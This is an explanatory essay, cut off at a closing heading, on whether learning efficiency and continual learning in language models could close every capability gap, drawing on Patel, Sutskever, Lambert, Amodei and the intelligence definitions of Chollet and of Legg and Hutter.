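# Learning efficiency and continual learning as the capability that could supply all others

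## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Learning efficiency is how much skill a person, animal or machine gains from a given amount of data, practice and prior knowledge. Researchers who count only the data call it sample efficiency. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use, without the loss of earlier abilities. A new employee shows both when she learns an office's habits within a few weeks and still remembers them a year later, without losing the skills she already had. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have these abilities only in part, and researchers disagree about how much the shortfall matters.

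These models are uneven. One that writes working software may still be poor at guessing which of two drafts a particular editor will like. Such a shortfall is a capability gap, a skill that some goal or job requires and the system lacks. Developers can work through the gaps one by one, but a system that learned quickly on the job and kept what it learned might fill them itself, in which case every remaining weakness would be temporary. A keystone capability is one that would let a system acquire the other abilities it lacks. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the lack of such on-the-job learning is the fundamental problem with language models. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence itself as efficiency in acquiring skills.

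### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start random. Training adjusts them gradually, and they store whatever the model learns.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to keep language models up to date, divides training into three stages. In pre-training, the model reads a huge body of text (books, websites, academic papers) and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the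 model's weights slightly to lower the average penalty, then repeats the process. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, applies the same kind of penalty to instructions paired with good answers. In the third, alignment, people's judgements about which answers are better guide further changes to the weights. The term "fine-tuning" is also used more broadly for any further training of an already trained model on new data, which includes both later stages.

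During deployment, the period in which people use the model, its weights normally stop changing, and the model is called frozen. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

The main technical reason for freezing is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large ones. It happens because training computes each correction from the current task's examples alone. If a developer teaches a network five tasks in order, then during the fifth, training doesn't measure the damage its corrections do to weights that the first task depended on. Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn anything new.

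The cost of retraining is another reason, although it is sometimes overstated. Developers can update a model by continuing to train it on new material, with some old data mixed in to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues devote a section of their survey to this procedure, continual pre-training, and call it the more practical route when computing power is short, though the risk of forgetting remains. A reader makes the same point in a comment on an article in Transformer, which overstates the cost by saying that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material.

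Learning from users' feedback is also risky because millions of people may share the same weights. If every piece of feedback changed those weights, malicious users could easily make the model racist, and well-meaning users could eventually undo its original training.

### What survives the end of a session

A frozen model can still get better at a task while someone works with it. Its answers often improve when its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time, includes examples or corrections. This is called in-context learning. The improvement comes from the context window while the weights stay fixed, and it ends with the session. VentureBeat quotes engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as writing that for AI agents on long projects, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

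Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast describes a model that learns from a few corrections but loses what it learned when the session ends. When he co-writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first four paragraphs or so. After he rewrites a paragraph himself, shows the model his version and tells it bluntly that its own was poor, it can give good suggestions for the next one. The next essay starts with bad suggestions again. This is one user's impression from mid-2025, not a measurement, but it is what we should expect of a system whose weights did not change.

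Pre-training is the reverse case, because its learning lasts but is slow. What a model learns is stored in its weights and available in every later session, but learning it takes more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a related criticism of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result. He argues that AI systems learn less than people do from each such update, though he considers the difference one of degree and thinks it is narrowing.

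Developers try to work around the loss at the end of a session with external memory, which consists of notes, files or records stored outside the model and later loaded back into its context window. The harness, the software that feeds a model input, manages its context window and runs its tools, makes this possible. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes Claude using external memory to play a Pokémon video game over thousands of steps. The agent kept maps of the regions it had explored and notes on which attacks worked against which opponents, and it read them after each reset of its context window so that it could continue playing.

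Notes contain only what a person or program chose to write down. Compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled the context window and starts afresh from the summary, has the same limitation. Anthropic warns that over-aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. Patel reports that this happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it. A bigger window only partly solves the problem, because models recall material less accurately as the window fills. One cause, according to Anthropic, is that the model relates every token to every other, so a thousand tokens make a million pairs and a million tokens make a trillion.

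Whether a notes file counts as continual learning depends partly on how the term is defined. Transformer reserves the word "learning" for changes to the weights, and compares Claude to the man in the film *Memento* who tattoos clues on himself because he can form no new memories. But if continual learning means lasting improvement, notes qualify whenever they produce it without harming earlier abilities. This is the fairer test of the keystone claim, which concerns what a system can come to do. It leaves open whether notes can carry every kind of skill. The *Memento* comparison has some force here, since reading about how to ride a bicycle is not enough to be able to ride one.

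### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the claim needs four things to be true of a capability gap:

1. The missing skill is one that the system can learn at all.
2. The system can get the data and feedback that learning it requires.
3. It learns the skill within the time available.
4. It keeps what it learns, and combines it with what it learns next.

If all four premises hold for every gap, every gap is temporary. Fast learning secures only the premise about time, and continual learning secures only the one about keeping and combining what is learned. Even a superb learner could fail to close a gap because the skill isn't learnable or because the world doesn't supply the material to learn it from. Because the claim covers every gap, a single permanent one would refute it. A weaker claim, about most of the gaps in most paid work, would still hold if several were permanent.

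Formal theory can settle whether a problem is learnable by proving that no learner of a given kind will master it, however quickly it learns. If a human being has learned a skill, then some physical system can learn it, but a language model may not be able to, because it has no body and a quite different design.

Whether a learner can get enough data and feedback is a practical question, so the useful evidence comes from people who have tried to deploy these systems and from products already in use. Feedback on many skills is slow or unclear. An engineer, for example, may retire before anyone knows whether her bridge will last as long as she intended. A learner can partly make up for this by judging its own work, but Greenblatt argues that AI systems do this less well than people because they lack a judgement of their own success that stays accurate even when they are optimising against it.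 He adds that sample efficiency matters most when outside feedback is scarce. The premises therefore depend on each other slightly, because a learner that needs fifty examples can succeed where only sixty are available.

The evidence for the premise about time comes from measurement. Researchers can give people and AI systems the same unfamiliar task and compare how much practice each needs, or build benchmarks (standard tests) that put a system in a new environment and count the steps it takes.

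Testing whether a system can keep and combine what it learns requires teaching it several things in a row and then testing it on all of them. Chen and colleagues distinguish forward transfer, in which old knowledge helps with a new task, from backward transfer, in which new knowledge improves performance on an old one. The keystone claim relies heavily on forward transfer, since without it the hundredth skill would take as much training as the first. Safety tests are also relevant to this premise, because later learning could erode a system's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests.

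### How long "temporary" is

The word "temporary" has little content until someone attaches a length of time to it. A simple sum gives one:

*time to close a gap = (practice trials needed × time per trial) + time to consolidate*

Consolidation means writing a gain into notes or weights so that it lasts, and checking that nothing else has broken. In an example with invented numbers, one learner needs 50 trials to acquire a skill, another needs 50,000, and each takes one day to consolidate it.

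| Trials needed | One minute per trial | One week per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 1 day | about 50 weeks |
| 50,000 | about 36 days | about 958 years |

A one-minute trial might be a small repair to a program, followed by a run of its tests. At that rate even the very inefficient learner finishes in about five weeks, and an employer might well accept the wait. A one-week trial might be an advertising campaign, judged by the week's sales. The efficient learner then needs about a year, and the very inefficient learner, which needs a thousand times as many trials, takes most of a millennium. A gap is temporary, for a given system and a given purpose, when the time to close it is shorter than the time for which someone will need the skill. The efficient learner's gap in advertising is therefore temporary only if someone will need the skill for more than about 50 weeks.

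Software can get through slow practice faster than a person can, because many copies can practise at once. A thousand copies of the inefficient learner, running 50 campaigns each, would also finish in 50 weeks. This works only if somebody can merge what the copies learned and if no trial depends on the outcome of the one before. It still uses up 50,000 real campaigns.

Consolidation can account for most of the time a learner needs. Suppose that gains become permanent only when the developer releases a new model, and that this takes 180 days. With one-minute trials, the efficient learner then needs 180 days and the inefficient one about 215, so a thousandfold advantage in learning efficiency saves about five weeks. A learner that never consolidates must repeat its practice in every session, which takes 50 minutes each working day for as long as the job lasts.

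### Who closes the gap

A gap in an AI system's skills is self-closed if the system acquires the missing skill through its own experience in deployment, and developer-closed if it stays open until the system's developer trains and releases a new model that has the skill. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, described developer-closed gaps to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that each new model catches up with people in some of the areas where people are ahead, but is then held back by the areas where it is still weak or cannot check its own work.

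Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a small example of people doing this work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window. Anthropic's engineers noticed this and added context resets to the harness to compensate. They cite the case to show how assumptions about what a model cannot do become outdated as models improve.

Whether developers or the system itself closes a gap matters a great deal for the keystone claim, though a customer may not care if new models come often enough. A series of improving releases is good evidence that developers can find and fix weaknesses, but weak evidence that a system in use could do the same. Developers are also most likely to fix the weaknesses they measure. In the same discussion with Patel, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future he thinks unlikely,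 in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment, but nobody solves continual learning and a gap remains between those settings and the real world.

Mixed cases are easier to sort by asking who supplied the practice and whether the next session starts from the improved version. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment, not yet peer reviewed, in which researchers at six American universities let a language model edit its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model found the edit itself, but the researchers chose the subject and gave it practice problems with graded answers. Each session started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate across sessions.

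## Why some researchers call learning on the job the decisive missing ability, and why others disagree

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, bases his case on more than a hundred hours of building small tools to help produce his podcast. He wanted models to turn automatic transcripts into readable prose, pick out clips to post online and help him write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, even though these are short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output, which language models ought to be good at.

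The model's failure to improve bothered him more than its score. A new human assistant might also start at five out of ten, but she would get better. With a model, all he could do was rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions it reads at the start of every session. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending a student away at her first mistake and giving notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never played. Even with better notes, the next student wouldn't be able to play. His human editors became very good by noticing many small things for themselves, such as what excites him and what his audience responds to, without anyone having to design exercises for them.

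Patel concludes that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence. Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's newest model, could rewrite a transcript but couldn't learn his preferences, so he still hired a person. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that models would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on those tasks is easy to collect. Patel answered that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He argued that a model might do many of the tasks passably but couldn't work as an employee without a growing understanding of the firm.

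The argument depends on how fast the model and the human each improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores five out of ten at editing, and a new human editor starts at three but gains half a point a month. She catches up after four months and then pulls ahead. Now suppose the developer releases a new model every two months, each one point better than the last. The model then also gains half a point a month, and the editor never catches up. Patel's conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that new releases don't bring the kind of improvement he wanted. That assumption is reasonable for knowledge of one podcaster's taste, since no developer trains a model on it, but much weaker for general editing skill.

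Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the trouble with the essays was a "Skill Issue". He argued that far more work could have gone into the tools, though he didn't think it would have been a good use of Patel's time yet. Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcasting tasks, but that nobody had made this into an easy product. He also thought something else held models back in most useful work, such as programming, where they were often just confused.

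An advertisement that Patel ran with his September 2026 discussion says his team now uses Grok Bot, an AI agent from xAI, which reads a file of his preferences, suggests edits to rough cuts and sends him candidate clips. Picking clips was one of the tasks at which AI had disappointed him. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and he still employs editors. But if the description is fair, an agent using a notes file now does part of a job for which he had thought notes were too crude.

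Experience like Patel's can show that a capable, motivated user failed to make a model improve with the tools available at the time. It can also reveal obstacles that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. It is much less useful for identifying the cause, because a model that never grasped his taste and one that grasped it and then lost it would both disappoint him the next morning. In his essay-writing sessions, though, the model learned from his corrections and lost the lesson only when the session ended. This supports the premise about keeping what is learned, but gives little reason to think that models learn too slowly.

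### Training in skills one at a time

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) adds an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. A whole industry now builds environments for reinforcement learning, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a skill, such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, and receives a mark for the result. Patel argues that all this advance practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't close. By AGI he means something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He points out that people don't rehearse every piece of software they might one day need. He also quotes Millidge, who likens paying doctors and other experts billions of dollars for worked answers to the era of expert systems, when engineers wrote specialists'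 reasoning into programs by hand.

Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel argues that someone would have to train the model for the way this particular laboratory prepares its slides, then train it again for the laboratory's next small task, and that this wouldn't be worth the effort. In his view, people are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a few words of explanation.

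One reply is that building in a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it again for every customer. Patel grants this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is particular to one company. Another reply is that developers only need to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that nobody would have to teach such a researcher to make PowerPoint slides. A commenter on the essay answered that these systems could turn a decade of remaining work into a few years just by speeding up ordinary research, writing the code and analysing the experiments.

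The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company can expect models that learn well and still want something to sell before they arrive. If an Excel environment pays for itself within a year, buying it is little evidence of what the developer expects the year after. The spending does suggest that current models don't learn such skills well enough on their own to satisfy customers.

### Sutskever's superintelligent student

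Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel about the importance of continual learning. In November 2025, in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he argued that the term AGI had led researchers to aim at the wrong thing. If AGI means a system that can already do everything, he reasoned, then a human being isn't one, because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning it later. Sutskever would instead build a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a keen student who knows very little, and send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, with a period of trial and error as part of its deployment. He agreed when Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, as opposed to one that already knows how, which is very close to the keystone claim.

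He thinks today's models are nearly the opposite. If one student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another practises for 100 hours and also does very well, Sutskever and Patel both expect the second to have the better career. Models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more.

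Sutskever thinks that what models lack most is generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to cases they haven't practised. A model with a perfect memory but poor generalisation would remember everything that happened at work and still draw the wrong lessons. He also thinks models would learn faster if they could better estimate how well they are doing. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it has finished a task and been scored, which may take thousands of steps. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that she has blundered. Researchers call such a running estimate of success a value function, and Sutskever believes that a teenager learning to drive has a very reliable one. His argument therefore mainly concerns the premise about time, and partly the one about feedback.

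He gave Patel little evidence that anyone can build such a learner. People show that it is possible in principle. He said he has ideas about how they learn this way but isn't free to discuss them. His company has raised $3 billion to pursue its ideas, so he isn't a neutral judge of their promise.

### Copies that pool what they learn

One good learner would be worth about as much as one good employee, but Patel's larger claim is about many copies of that learner. In his June 2025 essay, he imagines the copies doing different jobs throughout the economy, each learning as a person would, and then merging what they have learned, which people can't do. One model would in effect be learning every job at once. If 1,000 occupations each took a year to learn, the merged model would learn them all in a year, while a person would need a thousand years. The model might quickly come to function as a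 superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, without any new algorithm.

Merging would give the model breadth, but it could practise 1,000 trades and still be no better at surgery than a competent surgeon. For it to surpass specialists in their own fields, lessons from one trade would also have to improve its work in others.

Sutskever doubted that one company's model would absorb everything. He agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, but he expected companies to specialise. One company, for example, would use a great deal of computing power and experience to become superb at litigation, and its competitors wouldn't think it worth learning the same things. Patel objected that the first company to have such a learner could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his intuition still went the other way. He also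 expected diminishing returns from copies in research, which benefits from people who think differently. By December Patel had accepted diminishing returns too. He wrote that the first 1,000 copies working as consultants would learn a great deal, but the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed.

Storing so much in one model is also a problem. O'Neill and Partridge argue in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that remembering gets harder as the scope of what a system tries to remember grows, so continual learning is manageable for a specialised model and very hard for a general one. Both work at Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses and would profit if customers wanted specialised ones.

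Patel himself has begun to describe a future where large companies have their own versions of a model's weights. In August 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared changing to a different AI to firing an employee who has spent months getting to know the organisation and replacing her with a new intern. A large company could run its own version efficiently because many employees and agents would use it at once. An individual might get less than a hundredth as much from the same computing power. If companies keep separate versions, what those versions learn is no longer pooled automatically. Someone has to merge them, and a company may refuse to share with competitors what its copy has learned.

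Many copies can also make up for slow learning, as with the advertising campaigns described earlier. The commenter on Patel's December essay suggested treating all of a developer's agents as one collective. It might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but it would have tens of thousands of copies collecting it. If a person takes a year to learn a skill, 10,000 copies could gather the data for it in about five weeks. The commenter made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

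### Lambert's case for better systems

Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered Patel in the summer of 2025 with *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for AI's current path. He objects to using people as the standard, and writes that the industry has stopped trying to build a bird and is now trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737. He thinks language model systems will learn continually, but not in the way people do.

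Lambert thinks that developers need only keep scaling up these systems, meaning the model together with its memory and the software around it, to get something indistinguishable from human learning. He had already found that ChatGPT's memory feature worked much better than before, and he expected it to start to seem magical with the models of the next 18 months. He also denies that an AI has to replace a worker outright to count as AGI. His evidence about memory, like Patel's, comes from personal experience, and their experiences differed.

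*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the same side, arguing that context and memory can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. The essay proposes a training method but acknowledges that it is an untested sketch. The growth of context windows gives this hope some support. They have been growing about thirtyfold a year, according to *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts will be slow and expensive without considerable progress in hardware and algorithms.

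Much of the expense comes from the key-value cache, a working record that the model keeps of every token in its context window. Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Its cache grows by 320 kilobytes with each token, so after about 440,000 tokens it takes up more room than the model's weights, which are about 140 gigabytes. An hour of video comes to around a million tokens, so six months of full-time work recorded on video, or roughly 1,000 hours, would need a cache of about 320 terabytes. Researchers have several ways to shrink the cache, and Patel doubts that architecture is the main obstacle. But he thinks a cache that grows with everything the model learns can't be the answer, and that lasting lessons have to go back into the weights.

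Lambert's reply addresses the premise that a system keeps what it learns. He doesn't show that notes can capture every lesson, and Patel's saxophone example is a fair challenge to that idea.

### Whether broad training makes learning on the job unnecessary

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, which Transformer contrasts with the views of Patel and Sutskever. By 2026 he was questioning whether continual learning was needed at all. In a discussion with Patel that February, he admitted it was a puzzle that models train on trillions of words while people see far fewer. But he said that models start from scratch, and that once trained they learn and adapt very well within a context of a million tokens. He described making contexts longer as an engineering problem. He also expects reinforcement learning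 to follow the same course as pre-training. Reinforcement learning started with narrow tasks such as competition mathematics, moved on to programming and is now spreading to many others, and he thinks this breadth will increasingly bring general ability.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, sums up Amodei's position as "the puzzle probably doesn't matter". In the same month, Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted continual learning was necessary, though nobody knew yet, and that leaving it out might even make AI systems safe.

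Amodei's position makes economic sense because a developer pays for training once, however wasteful it is, and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Broad training may give a model a large stock of skills, but only ones the developer could foresee. A training run that ended in March can't cover the preferences of a manager who joined in June. Broad training may also make a model better at learning within a session, which would help with the new manager, but the model would still be learning on the job, in its context window. Amodei and Patel would then agree that models need to learn quickly from little data, and would disagree about whether what they learn has to be stored in the weights.

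Patel doubts that reinforcement learning will produce such a general ability, because it works best on tasks that a model can repeat thousands of times under identical conditions. He calls this property grindability. Models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item online. A thousand agents can work on the same programming problem, each with its own copy of the software, but Amazon would block a thousand bots trying out its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites at considerable expense, but they can't replay an election campaign or the founding of a company a thousand times to find out which decision made the difference. People can't either, but this limits them less because they need fewer examples.

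Patel also cites Amodei's remark to him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse with long ones. Patel argues that if skill at short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, it is hard to see how practice at office tasks would prepare a model to build a business. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark.

The researchers in Patel's September 2026 discussion didn't settle the matter. Millidge said that reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice. Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, they call it AGI, and after a month or so they begin to find it dumb. Perhaps users take about that long to run into demands that the training didn't cover. O'Neill was unsure how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

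Patel no longer treats broad training as a rival to learning on the job. In 2025 he could see no obvious way to add continual learning to language models. In June 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that broad training would produce agents competent enough to do real work, where they would meet problems that no training environment had contained. After a successful week, the developer would train what the agent had learned into the model's weights. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power already goes to serving users, and that the experience gained from this work does almost nothing to improve the model.

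## Formal theory: intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and the limits on any learner

How much an agent learns from a week of work depends both on the agent and on how much there is to learn from the work. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet tried to separate the two by defining a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a chosen range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how much the tasks differed from those it had practiced.

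Chollet objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. Building IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, taught researchers almost nothing that applied beyond similar board games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well has shown that she can learn, and she could probably learn other things too. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developer can supply the skill, either by writing the knowledge in by hand or by providing so much training data that the machine rarely meets anything new. Chollet's example is a look-up table that finds the most similar situation on record and repeats the action stored there. With enough recorded play, it could master any video game while hardly generalising at all.

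### Chollet's formula

Chollet distinguishes a learner from the "skill program" it produces. The learner, such as a procedure for training neural networks, works through practice situations and receives feedback. The resulting program, such as a trained network that plays one game, then faces new situations on its own. In these terms, a frozen language model is mainly a skill program, and the learner is its developer's training procedure. The model is also a learner to the extent that it learns in context.

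Chollet measures knowledge and experience on one scale using algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Complexity can also be relative to something already known. If a learner has half of a solution, the complexity of the whole solution relative to that half is roughly the length of the other half.

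The formula, for a system that has to reach a sufficient level of skill, is:

*I = average over tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]*

- *I* is the system's intelligence over the scope, which is the set of tasks under consideration.
- *ω* is the value that the person doing the measuring places on a task, and *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice and feedback, and *p(C)* is its probability. The sum (*Σ*) includes only curricula that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that gets there half the time loses about half its credit.
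- *GD*, generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing after combining what the system knew at the start with the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. (Chollet's wording calls this the share "explained", but his formula gives the share left unexplained.)
- *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before it began.
- *E*, for experience, is the amount of relevant information, new to the system, that practice offered it, divided by the length of the solution. If the system fails to absorb a lesson, the lesson counts again the next time.

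Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. Suppose a learner sees two labelled points on a line, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The short rule "true if positive" fits both, but it mislabels a new point at −0.1 whose label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that past success didn't require.

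An example with invented numbers compares three systems that reach the same skill at one task. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and *ω*, *θ* and the probability of the curriculum are all 1. The first two systems start with 200 bits of the solution, get 40 more from each of ten lessons, and have to work out the remaining 400 themselves. One of them, the fast learner, needs to see each lesson once, while the other, the slow learner, needs to see each one ten times. The third system starts with 900 bits that its developer wrote in by hand, and has to get 50 from practice and work out the last 50.

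| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Mostly built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner needed ten times as much experience as the fast one and scores one-seventh as high. The scores differ by less than the experience does because the denominator also includes priors, which are the same for both learners. The third system needed the least practice but scores lowest.

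An employer who wants the job done by Friday should choose the third system. A Chollet score is therefore a poor predictor of how soon a capability gap will close, because knowledge that would help close the gap lowers the score. It is a better predictor for skills that no developer could have foreseen and built in.

The formula also leaves out continual learning. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that a system returns to its original state at the start of each new task, so it could score very well and still forget every skill as soon as it began the next. He thinks the set-up could be extended to lifelong learning. The formula counts information rather than time, so a learner that needs 50 trials gets the same score whether each trial takes a minute or a week. Chollet mentions the time, computing power, energy and risk of learning only as things another definition might include.

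Even a very high score wouldn't show that every gap closes, because the score is an average over a scope of tasks. Chollet defines a system's own scope as the valued tasks it can learn to a sufficient standard, which excludes any task it can never learn. If someone else chooses the tasks, an unlearnable task contributes zero, but a system that scores 1 on the other 99 of 100 equally valued tasks still averages 0.99, even though that one permanent gap would refute the keystone claim.

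### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Twelve years before Chollet, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is:

*Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V*

The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, including those with random elements. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, which never exceeds 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

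Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Intelligence tests treat 10 as the correct answer, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

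Legg and Hutter illustrate the choice between early and eventual success with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per round. The other spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2 points, and earns 1 point per round from then on. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 points to 36. The second draws level after 640 rounds, and by round 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much early reward matters. Legg and Hutter let each environment determine this, since an environment can give more reward for early success or for late success.

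Legg and Hutter's measure rewards eventual performance because *V* counts all the reward an agent collects, without dividing it by the practice the agent needed. Learning speed still matters, since a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning, and Legg and Hutter point out that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data. If the three systems in the table did the same job for years, the slow learner would end up only slightly behind the fast one, and the system with built-in knowledge would probably come first. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result, writing that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of ready-made answers.

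Universal intelligence is no better than Chollet's measure at revealing a permanent gap. Deep Blue scores very low despite its chess, partly because it can do nothing else and partly because chess is complicated and so has a tiny weight. Because of the same weighting, an agent that is hopeless at one complicated profession loses almost none of its score. Legg and Hutter describe an agent, called AIXI, that gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

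### Objections to the two definitions

Nobody can calculate either score exactly for a real system, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their measure. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) similarly objects that a measure of Chollet's kind would need an oracle to determine how hard each task is. Chollet proposes using a computable approximation and presents the formula as a guide to research and test design.

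Complexity also depends on the programming language. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) calls both definitions highly subjective and points out that the right choice of reference computer can make any software agent optimal on Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter had argued that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But 20 extra bits change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Chollet's measure is less affected because it uses ratios, and 20 bits make little difference to a ratio between programs thousands of bits long. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of Legg and Hutter's attention to performance in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

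Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that Chollet's definition assumes a constant rate of learning. Suppose one student learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down, while another starts slowly but is faster over the last 10%. Chen asks which of them is more intelligent. Chollet would answer that a comparison has to fix a level of skill in advance, so the first student might win at 80% and the second at 99%. That is a fair answer, but it gives up a single ranking, which matters for jobs where the last few percentage points are the valuable ones.

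Chen also objects that learning efficiency becomes vague when a problem has no agreed right answer, and that Chollet avoids this only by taking human behaviour as the standard. Chollet accepts that his standard is human. He thinks intelligence can currently be meaningfully assessed only within the range of tasks people care about, and calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but "necessary". A human standard fits the keystone claim, which is about skills that people want. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction.

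*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for the kind of abstract puzzle in his ARC benchmarks rather than general intelligence. New kinds of puzzle could meet this objection without any change to his formula. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker has a broader objection. He doubts that the whole broad idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though he finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the true definition, and the keystone claim doesn't need one, because it depends on what efficient learning can achieve, whether or not we call it intelligence.

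### No free lunch

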